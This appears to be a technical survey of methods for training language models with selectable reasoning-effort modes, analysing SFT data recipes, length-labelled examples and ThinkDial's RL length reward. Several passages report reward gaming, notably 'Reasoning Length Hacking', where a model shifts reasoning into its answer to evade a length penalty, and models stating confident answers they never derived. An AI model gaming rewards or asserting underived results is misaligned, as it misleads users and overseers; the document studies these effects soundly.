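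The medium version stops after about 10,900 tokens, in the middle of simplifying a square root. Its new answer gives the radius of the first circle as 5 instead of 3.75, then gives the length as 6, citing "detailed calculations". The low version stops after about 5,600 tokens, partway through working out the coordinates of C. Its answer calls CD a tangent, although CD is a diameter of the second circle, and also gives the length as 6.

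All three examples passed the filter because their final answers are correct. Checking the answer does not show whether the model derived it, remembered it or guessed it. He and colleagues also required logical coherence, but the example with the false radius still passed. One example cannot show how common such cases are, but the team chose this one to represent the data, so it is unlikely to be among the worst. Training on examples like this teaches the model to state a conclusion confidently after an unfinished trace, whether or not the trace supports it. In many low-mode examples, the reasoning also continues in the answer, which the team later had to penalize during reinforcement learning.

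Developers can also shorten the reasoning without cutting it off. *ControlMed* (2025), which describes a medical language model, derives three versions of every long trace, each with a different length limit. A label (/short, /medium or /long) goes directly before the marker that starts the reasoning. As in ThinkDial, every problem appears at all three lengths, so the model cannot infer the length from the problem.

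### Borrowing a teacher that already has modes

After gpt-oss was released, other developers could use it as a teacher model that already varied its reasoning effort. They could select a mode and record the model's responses, without having to sort or cut them.

NVIDIA used the larger gpt-oss model in this way for its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a low-effort mode was introduced with responses that gpt-oss-120b wrote in its low mode, which made up 2% of the SFT examples and covered mathematics, science questions and instruction following. NVIDIA also removed the reasoning traces from a random 3% of examples to teach the model to answer without thinking. For the larger model in the family, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same kinds of tasks, but with responses from the medium mode of gpt-oss-120b. The resulting medium-effort mode is the lower of Ultra's two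 thinking modes, whereas gpt-oss-120b also has a low mode beneath its medium one.

In this kind of data, the label can indicate which teacher wrote the response as well as how long it is. Most of Ultra's ordinary mathematics examples come from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, which contributed 1.8 million responses with tools and 1.9 million without. The medium-effort mathematics examples come from gpt-oss, so the student learns to associate the label with that model's vocabulary and habits. This may help if gpt-oss reasons more concisely, but it is then hard to tell whether the student has learned to think less or to imitate a different model. The medium-effort examples also leave out programming and long agent tasks, so the student gets no direct practice with the label on those tasks during SFT.

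The choice of ordinary examples also affects the gap between modes. The later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA removed reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens to concentrate on well-developed, multi-step reasoning. This filter makes the regular mode longer and gives the model fewer chances to learn that an easy problem needs little thought. The paper also suggests that concise traces may take longer to learn from. When NVIDIA switched its main reasoning teacher from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Kimi K3, whose reasoning is denser, the student kept improving over several passes through the data, whereas with the earlier teacher it had mostly stopped improving after one. NVIDIA hypothesizes that a smaller student needs more exposure to absorb dense reasoning.

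### A public dataset with three modes

In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger collection built with gpt-oss-120b. They took about 175,000 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics, and 651,000 from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, after removing questions that ask for a proof. The model attempted each problem in its low, medium and high modes, with and without the ability to run Python code. It made eight attempts in each of these six configurations, producing 48 solutions per problem.

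The forum answers were too unreliable to use as references unchecked, so the team compared each one with 16 high-mode solutions. It kept the forum answer if at least one solution agreed with it. If none did, or if the forum gave no answer, the team used the most common answer among the 16 as the reference. The team checked the replaced answers by hand and found that most were noisy or incomplete. For problems that use the most common answer as the reference, "correct" means only that a solution agrees with the teacher's usual answer. The language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged whether each solution matched the reference.

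Du and colleagues then removed the easy problems. They discarded a problem if more than 80% of its 16 low-mode attempts were correct, which means 13 or more. This cut the competition set to 85,000 problems and the other set to 262,000. Finally, they deleted every solution with a wrong answer. The numbers that remained, in thousands, were:

| Mode | Without Python | With Python | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
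| High | 1,524 | 1,572 | 3,096 |
| Medium | 1,253 | 1,346 | 2,599 |
| Low | 812 | 990 | 1,802 |

The total is about 7.5 million solutions. Eight attempts at each of 347,000 problems would give 2.78 million solutions per configuration, so without Python about 55% of the high-mode attempts were kept, 45% of the medium ones and 29% of the low ones. The low mode looks weaker in these percentages than it was, because the team had already removed the problems on which it did best.

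Du and colleagues removed problems that the teacher nearly always solved in the lowest mode, whereas Yang and colleagues kept only problems that the teacher solved in every mode. Du and colleagues' filter leaves harder problems, but it also makes the examples less even across modes. For example, if gpt-oss-120b solves a problem nine times in ten in high mode and once in ten in low mode, that problem contributes about seven high examples and one low example without Python. Easier problems contribute similar numbers to both modes. The low label therefore appears more often with the easier problems in the set, and a student gets less practice at brief solutions to the hardest ones. A developer could correct this by taking equal numbers of examples from each mode for each problem, but would lose every problem that the low mode never solved.

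Only about 3% of the solutions are longer than 32,000 tokens, though some reach 128,000. Reserving enough memory for the longest ones throughout training would waste much of the computation, so Du and colleagues grouped the solutions by length and trained on the shorter groups first. This made training two to three times faster.

### Labeling responses by their measured length

A developer can also reverse the order of the work by collecting responses first and writing the labels afterwards. wenge-research's *CRE-SFT*, a project published on GitHub in 2025, counts the tokens in each reasoning trace and rounds the count up to the next power of two. For a trace of n tokens,

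label = 2^⌈log₂ n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A trace of 13 tokens gets the label 16, and one of 400 tokens gets 512. An example without a trace gets 0. In a sample from the data, a short comparison of 9.11 and 9.2 has the label 256.

The label appears in the system prompt as a "reasoning_effort score", with a note that a higher score calls for more reasoning. The prompt doesn't identify the number as a token limit, so the model has to learn this from the examples. The prompt also includes a warning that answers of the wrong length may be penalized, although SFT has no such penalty. The project trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base on one million examples: 40% programming, 40% mathematics and 10% general tasks, all with reasoning, and another 10% general tasks without reasoning.

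This method doesn't require a teacher model that follows length instructions, and no responses are discarded for missing a requested length. Each trace is longer than half its label but no longer than the label, so a model that reproduced this pattern perfectly would have an adherence error between −0.5 and 0.

Its main weakness is that the label may add little information beyond the problem itself. Most of the traces have fewer than 1,000 tokens, while those for programming problems usually have 2,000 to 8,000. A label of 8,192 therefore often goes with a programming problem. Unless the data include several responses to the same problem, the model is rarely trained on a 256-token attempt at a hard programming problem. The number of examples per label also matters. wenge-research reports that the trained model still tends to reason when the label is 0, and suggests that too few of the training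 examples (10%) had no reasoning.

*CtrlCoT* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines measured labels with many lengths for each problem. A language model first receives a problem and its correct answer, then writes a justification at three levels of detail. For a fourth, even shorter version, it also receives a concise human-written solution. The team keeps only the versions that end in the correct answer.

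It then shortens the shortest version further with LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes the tokens it rates as least important until a chosen fraction is left. LLMLingua-2 was not designed for mathematics and can delete numbers and operators, so the team first retrained it on examples that GPT-4 had shortened. The output was still choppy, so the team used the shortened texts to train an intermediate model to write at any of eight compression ratios from 0.3 to 1.0. On a separate set of problems, this model produced fluent traces of different lengths, and the team again removed those with wrong answers.

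A problem can have a range of traces from both sources. Fan and colleagues count the tokens in each trace and put the count in the prompt, which asks the model to use approximately that many tokens for reasoning. The count is exact for each training example, but the trained model follows it only loosely, and weaker models drift further from the requested length.

A test question about how many integers satisfy |x − 2| ≤ 5.6 shows why they avoided training the final model on the telegraphic texts. A model trained with TokenSkip, an earlier method that relies on deleting tokens, leaves out the inequality signs and correctly lists the eleven integers from −3 to 7, but counts only ten. The CtrlCoT model writes ordinary sentences, calculates 7 − (−3) + 1 = 11 and uses 131 tokens instead of 223.

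The filter in this recipe is weaker than it looks because the first prompts already include the correct answer, so a trace can end with that answer even if its steps don't lead there. The original models' traces are also short, averaging about 300 tokens on GSM8K and 580 on MATH500, so the results don't show whether the recipe would preserve the argument in a trace of 10,000 tokens.

### Random cuts that prepare a model for a hard cap

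When software cuts off a reasoning trace to enforce a thinking budget, the model has to answer from reasoning that may stop mid-sentence. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that when the budget was small, the model wrote longer answers to make up for the missing reasoning, which defeated the purpose of the cap. This effect disappeared after NVIDIA added examples with truncated traces to the SFT data.

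The later Nemotron models use variations on these examples. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA added a short stage of 350 training steps after the main SFT. It collected responses from the model and truncated 12% of the reasoning traces at random budgets. An advantage of using the model's own traces is that they resemble those it will have to continue from when software enforces a cap.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA again cut traces at random points and kept the original answers. In ThinkDial, a model instead writes a new answer from the shortened trace, and the team discards it if it is wrong. Keeping the original answer takes less compute and does not exclude hard problems, because cutting the trace does not change whether the answer is correct. But the answer may depend on steps that were cut, in which case the model learns to supply the missing steps in its answer or to state a result it has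 not derived.

Raschka explains that NVIDIA also masked the end-of-thinking marker that it inserted at the cut. If a developer cuts a 12,000-token trace after 3,000 tokens, the marker may fall in the middle of a calculation. Training on that marker with a weight of 1 would make the model more likely to stop thinking mid-calculation, even when nobody had set a budget. With a weight of 0, the model reads the marker but does not learn to write it at that point. The answer tokens keep their weight of 1, so the model still learns to answer after an interruption.

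*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to end overlong reasoning traces by itself after 20,000 thinking tokens. The team collected 10,709 traces, ended each one at that length and trained on them in the ordinary way, mixed with earlier SFT data. For the most part, the model then exceeded the limit more often than before. A likely reason is that each example contained about 20,000 tokens of reasoning and only one end marker, so nearly all of the training reinforced writing long traces.

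The team then masked the reasoning and trained the model on the end marker. It kept the answer in each example because its training software always added an unmasked end-of-text token, and without an answer the model would have learned to end its response directly after thinking. To separate the effect of the cut traces from that of additional training, the team also ran a comparison that replaced them with 10,709 ordinary examples. It chose a limit of 30,000 tokens because a limit of 20,000 had lowered benchmark scores.

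### What each label comes to mean

Because a model learns the meaning of a label from the examples, the same word can stand for different instructions.

| How developers make the examples | Label | What the label predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sort three correct responses by length | Low, medium or high prompt | The shortest, middle or longest of three solutions to the problem |
| Cut a complete trace | Low, medium or high prompt | A stop after about 25%, 50% or 100% of the trace |
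| Record a teacher that has modes | Name of a mode | The length and style that the teacher uses in that mode |
| Round the measured length up | Power of two | A range of token counts |
| State the measured length | Number of tokens | An approximate token count |
| Cut at random and mask the end marker | None described | Nothing, since software decides when thinking ends |

On a problem where a model would normally think for 16,000 tokens, a model that learned its low mode from cut traces should stop after about 4,000, even halfway through a calculation. One that learned from sorted responses should look for a solution that is short for that problem. If the examples came from gpt-oss-120b, the length should follow how long gpt-oss-120b thinks about problems of that difficulty in the chosen mode. With a CRE-SFT label of 4,096, the model should use between 2,049 and 4,096 tokens, even on a problem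 that needs only 100.

Customers who need to predict their costs benefit most from a numeric budget, if the model follows it. A named mode can adapt to the difficulty of the problem, but its cost is harder to predict. Accuracy also depends on whether the short training examples contain complete solutions. Sorted responses and responses from a teacher in low mode usually contain them, but a trace cut to a quarter of its length often ends before reaching the solution.

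## What supervised fine-tuning alone teaches

SFT on labeled examples can teach a model to write longer or shorter traces on request, but it is much less reliable at keeping the shorter traces accurate. Several teams have measured both effects in models that had SFT but no reinforcement learning with a length reward.

### More effort helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the short, middle and long responses they had collected from QwQ. They call these "tag" models because the system prompt acts as a tag that selects low, medium or high effort. They tested each effort level on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024, averaging five runs and allowing up to 16,384 tokens per response.

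Both models used significantly more tokens at high effort, so about 3,900 training examples were enough for the effort labels to change token use. But the extra tokens often didn't improve accuracy, and on GSM8K and MATH500, high effort was less accurate than low or medium effort. Low effort was consistently best on GSM8K, while medium and high effort were more useful on harder problems. In slides for the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, Yang and colleagues report the same pattern for general reasoning outside mathematics.

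Imitating QwQ's long responses can improve Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy much more on AIME 2024 than on GSM8K. Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.7% on AIME, while QwQ, the teacher, scored 45.3%. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scored 95.9% with an average of 295 tokens, while QwQ scored 95.2% with 761. The student therefore has almost nothing to gain on GSM8K, and any flaws it acquires in training can only lower its score there.

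### Do mistakes in the long examples explain the loss?

Yang and colleagues blame those bad habits. As evidence, they cite 100 training problems on which GPT-4o counted more faulty rounds in the longer responses.

The count alone is weak support, because a response with more rounds will contain more faulty ones even if the error rate per round stays the same. According to the conference slides, the proportion of faulty rounds also rises with effort, which partly answers this objection. GPT-4o's judgments are uncertain too. It had the correct final answer to compare with, which makes a wrong result easy to spot, but not a flawed step that happens to lead to the right result.

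Sorting the responses by length may also have created part of the pattern. QwQ's responses get longer when it makes a mistake and has to backtrack, so sorting tends to put those attempts in the high group. Long responses that explored a second method or checked correct work might have done less harm.

A masking experiment by Yang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They built long traces and masked the wrong steps, so the model could learn to write the corrections but not the mistakes. According to the slides, the results help validate the explanation. The results suggest that learning to write wrong steps does some harm, but not that it accounts for the whole gap between high and low effort.

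### Keeping only the shortest correct response

If the best amount of effort depends on the problem, a developer can let the model choose it. To do this, Yang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on their second dataset, which consists mainly of the tag model's shortest correct responses to 50,000 further problems. They named the new model TOPS, for "thinking-optimal scaling".

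The dataset has only about 26,000 examples, so roughly half of the 50,000 problems contributed nothing, presumably because the tag model failed on them in every mode. An easy problem usually contributes a short response, since low effort is enough to solve it, while a hard problem that the model solves only at high effort contributes a long one. TOPS is meant to learn this link between difficulty and length, but the link is a nuisance in data meant to teach labels.

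To test whether choosing the shortest response matters, the team trained another copy on a randomly chosen correct response to each problem. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean tokens:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 95.9%, 295 | 84.2%, 577 | 16.7%, 1,407 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, the teacher | 95.2%, 761 | 92.0%, 2,416 | 45.3%, 7,637 |
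| Random correct response | 95.0%, 938 | 90.2%, 2,670 | 39.3%, 7,691 |
| Shortest correct response (TOPS) | 95.8%, 412 | 91.5%, 1,883 | 43.3%, 7,260 |
| TOPS, then more SFT | 95.5%, 366 | 90.8%, 1,701 | 44.0%, 6,612 |
| TOPS, then preference training | 95.8%, 385 | 91.6%, 1,732 | 46.0%, 6,427 |

Compared with the random choice, TOPS used 56% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 29% fewer on MATH500 and 6% fewer on AIME, and it was more accurate on all three. The token savings are more certain than the accuracy gains, since the gain of 4 percentage points on AIME is only six more correct answers out of 150 attempts and could be partly luck.

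TOPS also varies the length of its reasoning more than its teacher, QwQ, does. It uses about 18 times as many tokens on an AIME problem as on a GSM8K problem, compared with 10 times for QwQ. Most of its token savings are on problems that don't need long reasoning.

The last two rows show a further round of training on 4,500 competition problems and the AIME papers from 1983 to 2023. The team sampled eight TOPS responses to each problem and again picked the shortest correct one. More SFT on these responses shortened the output by about a tenth but barely changed accuracy.

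Direct preference optimization (DPO) worked slightly better. It trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred response was the shortest correct one, and the rejected response was usually the longest wrong one. If a wrong response was shorter than the shortest correct one, the team added a pair that rejected it, so that the model would not learn to stop too soon. The model matched QwQ's accuracy with 49% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 16% fewer on AIME. Some of the AIME gain may come from practice on past AIME papers, which the first round did not include by design.

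Fan and colleagues trained a model to follow approximate token counts, then had it answer each problem under several budgets. They kept the shortest correct response to each problem and used these responses to train a version that takes no budget. This version's reasoning traces were shorter than the original model's at every difficulty level of MATH500, with larger percentage reductions on easier problems.

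Both methods improve the default length, which is useful to people who never change the setting, but neither lets the user set a thinking budget. A customer cannot ask TOPS for a rough answer to a hard question at a tenth of the usual cost, or for extra checking on an easy question.

### ThinkDial before reinforcement learning

ThinkDial keeps the three modes. He and colleagues tested a version that had SFT on ThinkDial's cut traces but no reinforcement learning. They compared it with a reference model that started from the same base model and had SFT on ordinary traces followed by reinforcement learning. Their composite score for high mode is the percentage of the reference model's accuracy that the tested model retains. For the other modes, it is the average of that percentage and the percentage of tokens saved.

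| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.0 | 60.7 | 93.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 97.2 |
| GSM8K | 61.1 | 73.9 | 99.8 |

In high mode, the model kept 93.1% of the reference accuracy on AIME 2024 and nearly all of it on GSM8K. He et al. describe the losses in high and medium mode as significant and attribute them to relying on SFT alone. The reference model had also been trained with reinforcement learning on 20,000 mathematics problems, so the comparison can't show that the mode labels caused the loss in high mode. A model trained only with SFT on ordinary traces would have been a better baseline for testing this.

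The low and medium scores are harder to interpret because token savings can offset a loss of accuracy. The low score on AIME 2024 is 66.0, so the percentage of tokens saved and the percentage of reference accuracy kept add up to 132. If the model saved 75% of the tokens, as the quarter-length training traces would suggest, it kept only 57% of the reference accuracy. If it saved 50%, it kept 82%.

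On GSM8K, low mode scores 12.8 points below medium mode, although it should save more tokens. Each score is the average of the percentage of tokens saved and the percentage of accuracy retained. Either low mode saved fewer tokens than medium mode, which would mean the model had not properly learned the label, or it retained at least 25.6 points less accuracy, on grade-school problems that the base model can solve without long reasoning.

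He et al. also cut the reference model's reasoning traces short and had it answer from what was left. On AIME 2024, this scored 47.1 in low mode and 40.5 in medium mode, well below the SFT model. On GSM8K, it scored 76.6 and 82.9, above the SFT model. SFT on cut traces therefore seems to teach the model more than to stop abruptly on hard problems, but on easy ones it did worse than the simple method it was meant to improve on.

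### Too many labeled examples shorten every mode

The amount of labeled data also affects the modes meant to keep their reasoning long. ThinkDial compared its standard mixture of about 6,000 mode examples and 12,000 ordinary traces with a mixture of 12,000 of each.

With 6,000 mode examples, the model matched or slightly exceeded the peak accuracy of one trained without any, and its high-mode traces stayed long. With 12,000, its traces became much shorter in every mode, and its peak accuracy dropped noticeably on medium and hard questions. Even when told to take unlimited time, the model no longer produced the long reasoning that the hard questions needed.

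A likely cause is that all three modes share the same weights, so training on short traces makes early stopping a little more probable under every label. Medium and low examples made up about 23% of the standard mixture, and doubling the mode examples would raise that share to about 35% if the balance between modes stayed the same. The larger set still paired the high label with complete traces, so the labels themselves do not explain the result.

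The team made these measurements during the first stage of reinforcement learning, not directly after SFT. That stage rewarded correct answers and had no length penalty, so the model could return to longer reasoning if that helped, but the shortening persisted. Developers therefore cannot count on later training to repair an SFT mixture with too many short examples.

### Labels based on measured length

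The two projects that label responses by their measured length give a more detailed picture of accuracy. wenge-research tested its CRE-SFT model at seven effort values. All scores are percentages:

| Effort value | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, first paper | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 51.0 | 45.4 | 91.9 | 56.9 | 51.5 |
| 512 | 42.7 | 37.9 | 91.5 | 56.1 | 50.9 |
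| 1,024 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 51.3 |
| 2,048 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 93.1 | 58.3 | 51.3 |
| 4,096 | 65.6 | 52.1 | 92.9 | 57.8 | 52.2 |
| 8,192 | 66.3 | 52.9 | 93.6 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
| 16,384 | 67.3 | 51.7 | 93.5 | 58.0 | 51.7 |

Shorter thinking appears to barely reduce accuracy except on AIME, but the AIME scores at the lowest values look too high for the lengths requested. The project sampled more than 300 test cases with targets under 8,000 tokens and found that most traces stayed within the limit, but it does not report the tokens used on each benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model with CRE-SFT, wrote 1,407 tokens per AIME 2024 problem and scored 16.7%. CRE-SFT is unlikely to have reached 51.0% with no more than 256 thinking tokens. It probably thought for much longer than the label allowed, or continued its reasoning in the answer.

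The same problem probably affects LiveCodeBench, where accuracy varies by only 1.5 percentage points across the whole range. Few of the programming examples had small labels, and accuracy would stay flat if small labels had no effect on the model in programming problems.

Accuracy also fell when the effort value rose from 256 to 512, by 8.3 pp on AIME 2024, 7.5 pp on AIME 2025 and 7.2 pp on AMC 2023, an easier contest in the same series. Chance is an unlikely explanation because accuracy fell on all three. wenge-research suggests that the model struggles to use medium-length budgets efficiently. Another possibility is that, on hard problems, the model follows a label of 512 more often than a label of 256, and loses accuracy because it thinks less. Token counts for each test would show which explanation is right.

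Fan and colleagues do report tokens, though for much shorter reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which are not reasoning models, and tested them at three strengths of compression. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean tokens:

| Test and model size | Original | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.2%, 317 | 79.8%, 193 | 77.1%, 125 | 75.6%, 113 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 91.6%, 299 | 89.3%, 198 | 87.7%, 171 | 85.8%, 138 |
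| GSM8K, 14B | 93.0%, 314 | 92.7%, 210 | 92.0%, 185 | 90.7%, 139 |
| MATH500, 3B | 63.2%, 576 | 54.4%, 403 | 51.2%, 356 | 46.8%, 315 |
| MATH500, 7B | 71.2%, 575 | 68.8%, 429 | 60.4%, 267 | 58.0%, 226 |
| MATH500, 14B | 75.8%, 584 | 72.4%, 408 | 69.2%, 319 | 66.6%, 271 |

The average length changes with the setting in every row, and accuracy falls whenever length does. For the 14B model, strong compression removes a little over half of the tokens on both tests and lowers accuracy by 2.4 pp on GSM8K and 9.2 pp on MATH500. The smallest model loses the most accuracy, and even mild compression lowers its MATH500 score by 8.8 pp.

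Prompting the original 7B model to be brief kept its MATH500 accuracy at 71.0% but saved only 11% of the tokens. SFT saved many more tokens but noticeably lowered accuracy.

How large that cost is depends on what the short examples contain. Fan and colleagues repeated the strong setting for the 7B model on MATH500 with parts of their recipe removed:

| Training data | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
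| Full recipe | 58.0% | 226 |
| Telegraphic traces instead of fluent ones | 54.2% | 224 |
| Deletion tool without retraining on mathematics | 52.0% | 237 |
| No versions written at different levels of detail | 51.4% | 299 |

With telegraphic traces, the model wrote almost exactly as much as with the full recipe but scored 3.8 percentage points lower. The label conveyed the length equally well in both cases, but the model reasoned less well at that length with telegraphic traces.

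### Why length is easier to teach than accuracy

Every labeled example demonstrates stopping early, which is a simple behavior to imitate. Solving a problem in fewer steps is a skill, and the examples demonstrate it only for problems that a person or model has already solved briefly. The usual filters widen the gap between the two because they keep a short response only if its answer is correct, so the data contain no examples in which brief thinking leads to a wrong answer.

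A user can select low mode for any problem, including one that the model cannot solve briefly. If the model has written 3,000 tokens in low mode without finding a solution, it is likely to stop and write something that looks like a confident, correct answer, because its training examples at that length nearly always end with one. SFT does not discourage this, since the loss measures how well the model predicts the example responses, not whether the model's own answers are correct. Averages also hide how loosely a single response can follow its mode label. SFT alone can therefore give users a setting that usually changes the length of the reasoning, but accuracy at each setting has to be measured separately on problems as hard as the ones they intend to ask.

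## Reinforcement learning with a length reward for each named mode

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so it can limit the reward for short reasoning to attempts that reach the right answer. ThinkDial does this with a length reward whose weight depends on which mode the prompt specifies (low, medium or high).

### Accuracy first, then length

He et al. started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on complete and cut traces. They then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 135 steps on 20,000 math problems, with 16 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens for each problem.

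The first 95 steps used only high-mode prompts and rewarded accuracy regardless of length, to bring the model to its best accuracy before training it to be brief. The last 40 steps used the same problems and added a length reward that depended on the mode.

In the first phase, the team used DAPO's dynamic sampling, which skips problems where all the rollouts are correct or all are wrong. It turned this off in the second phase because the length reward makes such problems useful for training again.

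### The reward, with an example

In the second phase, each response received this reward:

reward = correctness + α × length reward + spill-over term

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight α is 0 in high mode, 0.5 in medium and 1 in low. The spill-over term is +0.5 or −0.5 and depends on the wording of the answer, as explained below. He and colleagues adapted the length reward from Kimi k1.5, an earlier Moonshot model. It uses the quantity

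λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where length counts both the trace and the answer, and "shortest" and "longest" refer to the rollouts for the same problem. The shortest rollout therefore has a λ of 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct response gets λ as its length reward. A wrong response gets λ only if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short.

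Suppose a group has six rollouts, one correct and one wrong at each of 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens. The values of λ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. DAPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages in the last three columns. The spill-over term cancels out if it is the same for all six.

| Response | Reward, high | Reward, medium | Reward, low | Advantage, high | Advantage, medium | Advantage, low |
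|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | +1.00 | +1.40 | +1.61 |
| Correct, 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Correct, 8,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.51 | +0.12 |
| Wrong, 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.62 |
| Wrong, 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.62 |
| Wrong, 8,000 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.36 |

In high mode, training reinforces all correct responses equally. In low mode, it strongly reinforces the short correct response and barely reinforces the long one. The long correct response still scores 0.5 and no wrong response scores more than 0, so the length reward alone never makes a wrong response score higher than a correct one.

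On problems where every rollout is correct, however, training favors short responses as strongly in medium mode as in low mode. With three correct responses of 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens, the rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in low mode and 1.25, 1 and 0.75 in medium. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both modes.

If all the rollouts are wrong, the low-mode rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5, so training discourages the longest attempt. This teaches the model to give up sooner on problems it cannot yet solve, even though a longer attempt might solve them.

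The formula also contains no target length. It compares each rollout only with others for the same problem, so the pressure to shorten continues however short the responses become. The 50% and 75% reductions that He and colleagues wanted from medium and low mode come from the cut traces in the SFT data, not from this formula. How much reinforcement learning shortens responses further probably depends on when the developers stop training.

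### Reasoning that moved into the answer

During this training, the model increasingly ended its thinking trace early and continued reasoning in the answer, which He et al. call "Reasoning Length Hacking". Thinking tokens fell as intended, but answers grew so much that the model used more tokens in total than a version trained to avoid the problem.

One of their examples asks how many triples of nonnegative integers a, b and c add up to 300 and also satisfy

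a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

In every solution, one number is 100 and the other two are equally far above and below it. There is one triple with all three equal to 100, and six orderings for each distance from 1 to 100, which makes 601 triples. Without a penalty for spill-over, the model only restated the problem in its trace and then wrote that it was time to stop thinking. It solved the problem in the answer section, where it factored the equation, tried several approaches, corrected an earlier mistake and counted the triples. The stopping sentence was the one from the medium-mode training data, so the problem also occurred outside low mode.

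The length reward cannot have caused this by itself, because it counts the answer as well as the trace, so moving text from the trace to the answer does not shorten the response. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to the SFT data, especially the low-mode examples. Those examples had so much of each trace cut that the new answers often had to finish the solution. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the same pattern, because it kept accuracy high while the trace stayed short.

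Their remedy was the spill-over term, which gives a response +0.5 if its answer section contains none of a list of words and phrases that usually signal continued reasoning, and −0.5 if any appear. The list includes "Wait", "Let me think", "Actually", "Alternatively" and "However". With this term, thinking tokens still fell, answers stayed concise and total tokens fell. On the problem about triples, the model reasoned inside the trace, then gave a short summary and the correct count.

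The two values differ by 1, as much as the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. In the same low-mode group, a correct response of 8,000 tokens with "However" in its answer scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while a wrong response of 2,000 tokens without any listed word scores 0.5. Training can therefore favor a wrong answer over a right one because of a single word. In high mode, both responses would score 0.5.

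### What a list of words misses

A model can work through a calculation in its answer without writing "wait" or "however". *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in responses from Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, and had gpt-oss-20b judge whether each response contained visible reasoning. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B wrote 113 of these words across all its responses, so at least 77% of the responses contained none, but the judge found reasoning in 92%. On AIME 2024, the model wrote 24 such words, but its responses averaged 4,677 tokens and the judge found reasoning in 98% of them.

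The judge's standard was broad. It may have counted an ordinary worked solution as reasoning, even though a user might want one in the answer. But a reward based only on certain words doesn't distinguish a brief explanation from thousands of tokens of calculation. It also gives the model an incentive to drop those words and keep calculating in the answer. The token counts are better evidence that ThinkDial's penalty worked than the absence of keywords would be.

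The word list can also penalize an answer for the wrong reason. In the low-mode training example about two tangent circles, the answer uses "However" just before it states the length as 6 without deriving it. It would lose reward for using that word, although its real fault is too little reasoning. The high-mode answer to the same problem doesn't derive the result either, but it would get the full +0.5 because it contains none of the listed words. A token limit on the answer would be harder to evade, though developers would have to set it differently for tasks that need long answers.

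Developers can also reduce spill-over by changing the SFT data. Wang and colleagues obtained shorter non-thinking responses by using more data, raising the share of non-thinking examples, and drawing the thinking and non-thinking examples from different problems. A recipe that combined their findings cut the average non-thinking response on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while maintaining accuracy in both modes. ThinkDial, by contrast, used the same problems in all three of its modes.

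But some spill-over is useful. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on short solutions alone and another on a mixture of short solutions and long reasoning. With thinking turned off, the first scored 53.1% on MATH500 with 430 tokens per response, while the second scored 77.4% with 2,971. A mode without thinking tokens can therefore get much of its accuracy from reasoning in the answer, and counting only thinking tokens understates how many tokens it uses.

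### Testing ThinkDial's headline claims

He and colleagues say that medium mode halves token use with an accuracy loss below 10%, and that low mode cuts it by 75% with a loss below 15%. Their main table gives only a composite score, not accuracy or token counts. In high mode, the score is the percentage of the reference model's accuracy that the trained model keeps. In medium and low mode, it is the average of that percentage and the percentage of tokens saved. A score of 50 in medium or low mode is no achievement, because a model can get it by ignoring the mode and behaving exactly like the reference, or by not thinking at all and answering everything wrong.

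If low mode saves 75% of the tokens and keeps 85% of the accuracy, its score is (85 + 75) / 2 = 80. For medium mode, the claimed 90% of accuracy kept and 50% of tokens saved give (90 + 50) / 2 = 70. The table compares these scores with the published ones. Its last two columns show how much accuracy the model kept if it met the token target exactly, and how many tokens it saved if its accuracy loss exactly matched the stated limit.

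| Test and mode | Score implied by the claim | Published score | Accuracy kept if the token target was met | Tokens saved if the accuracy limit was met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, low | 80 | 63.4 | 52% | 42% |
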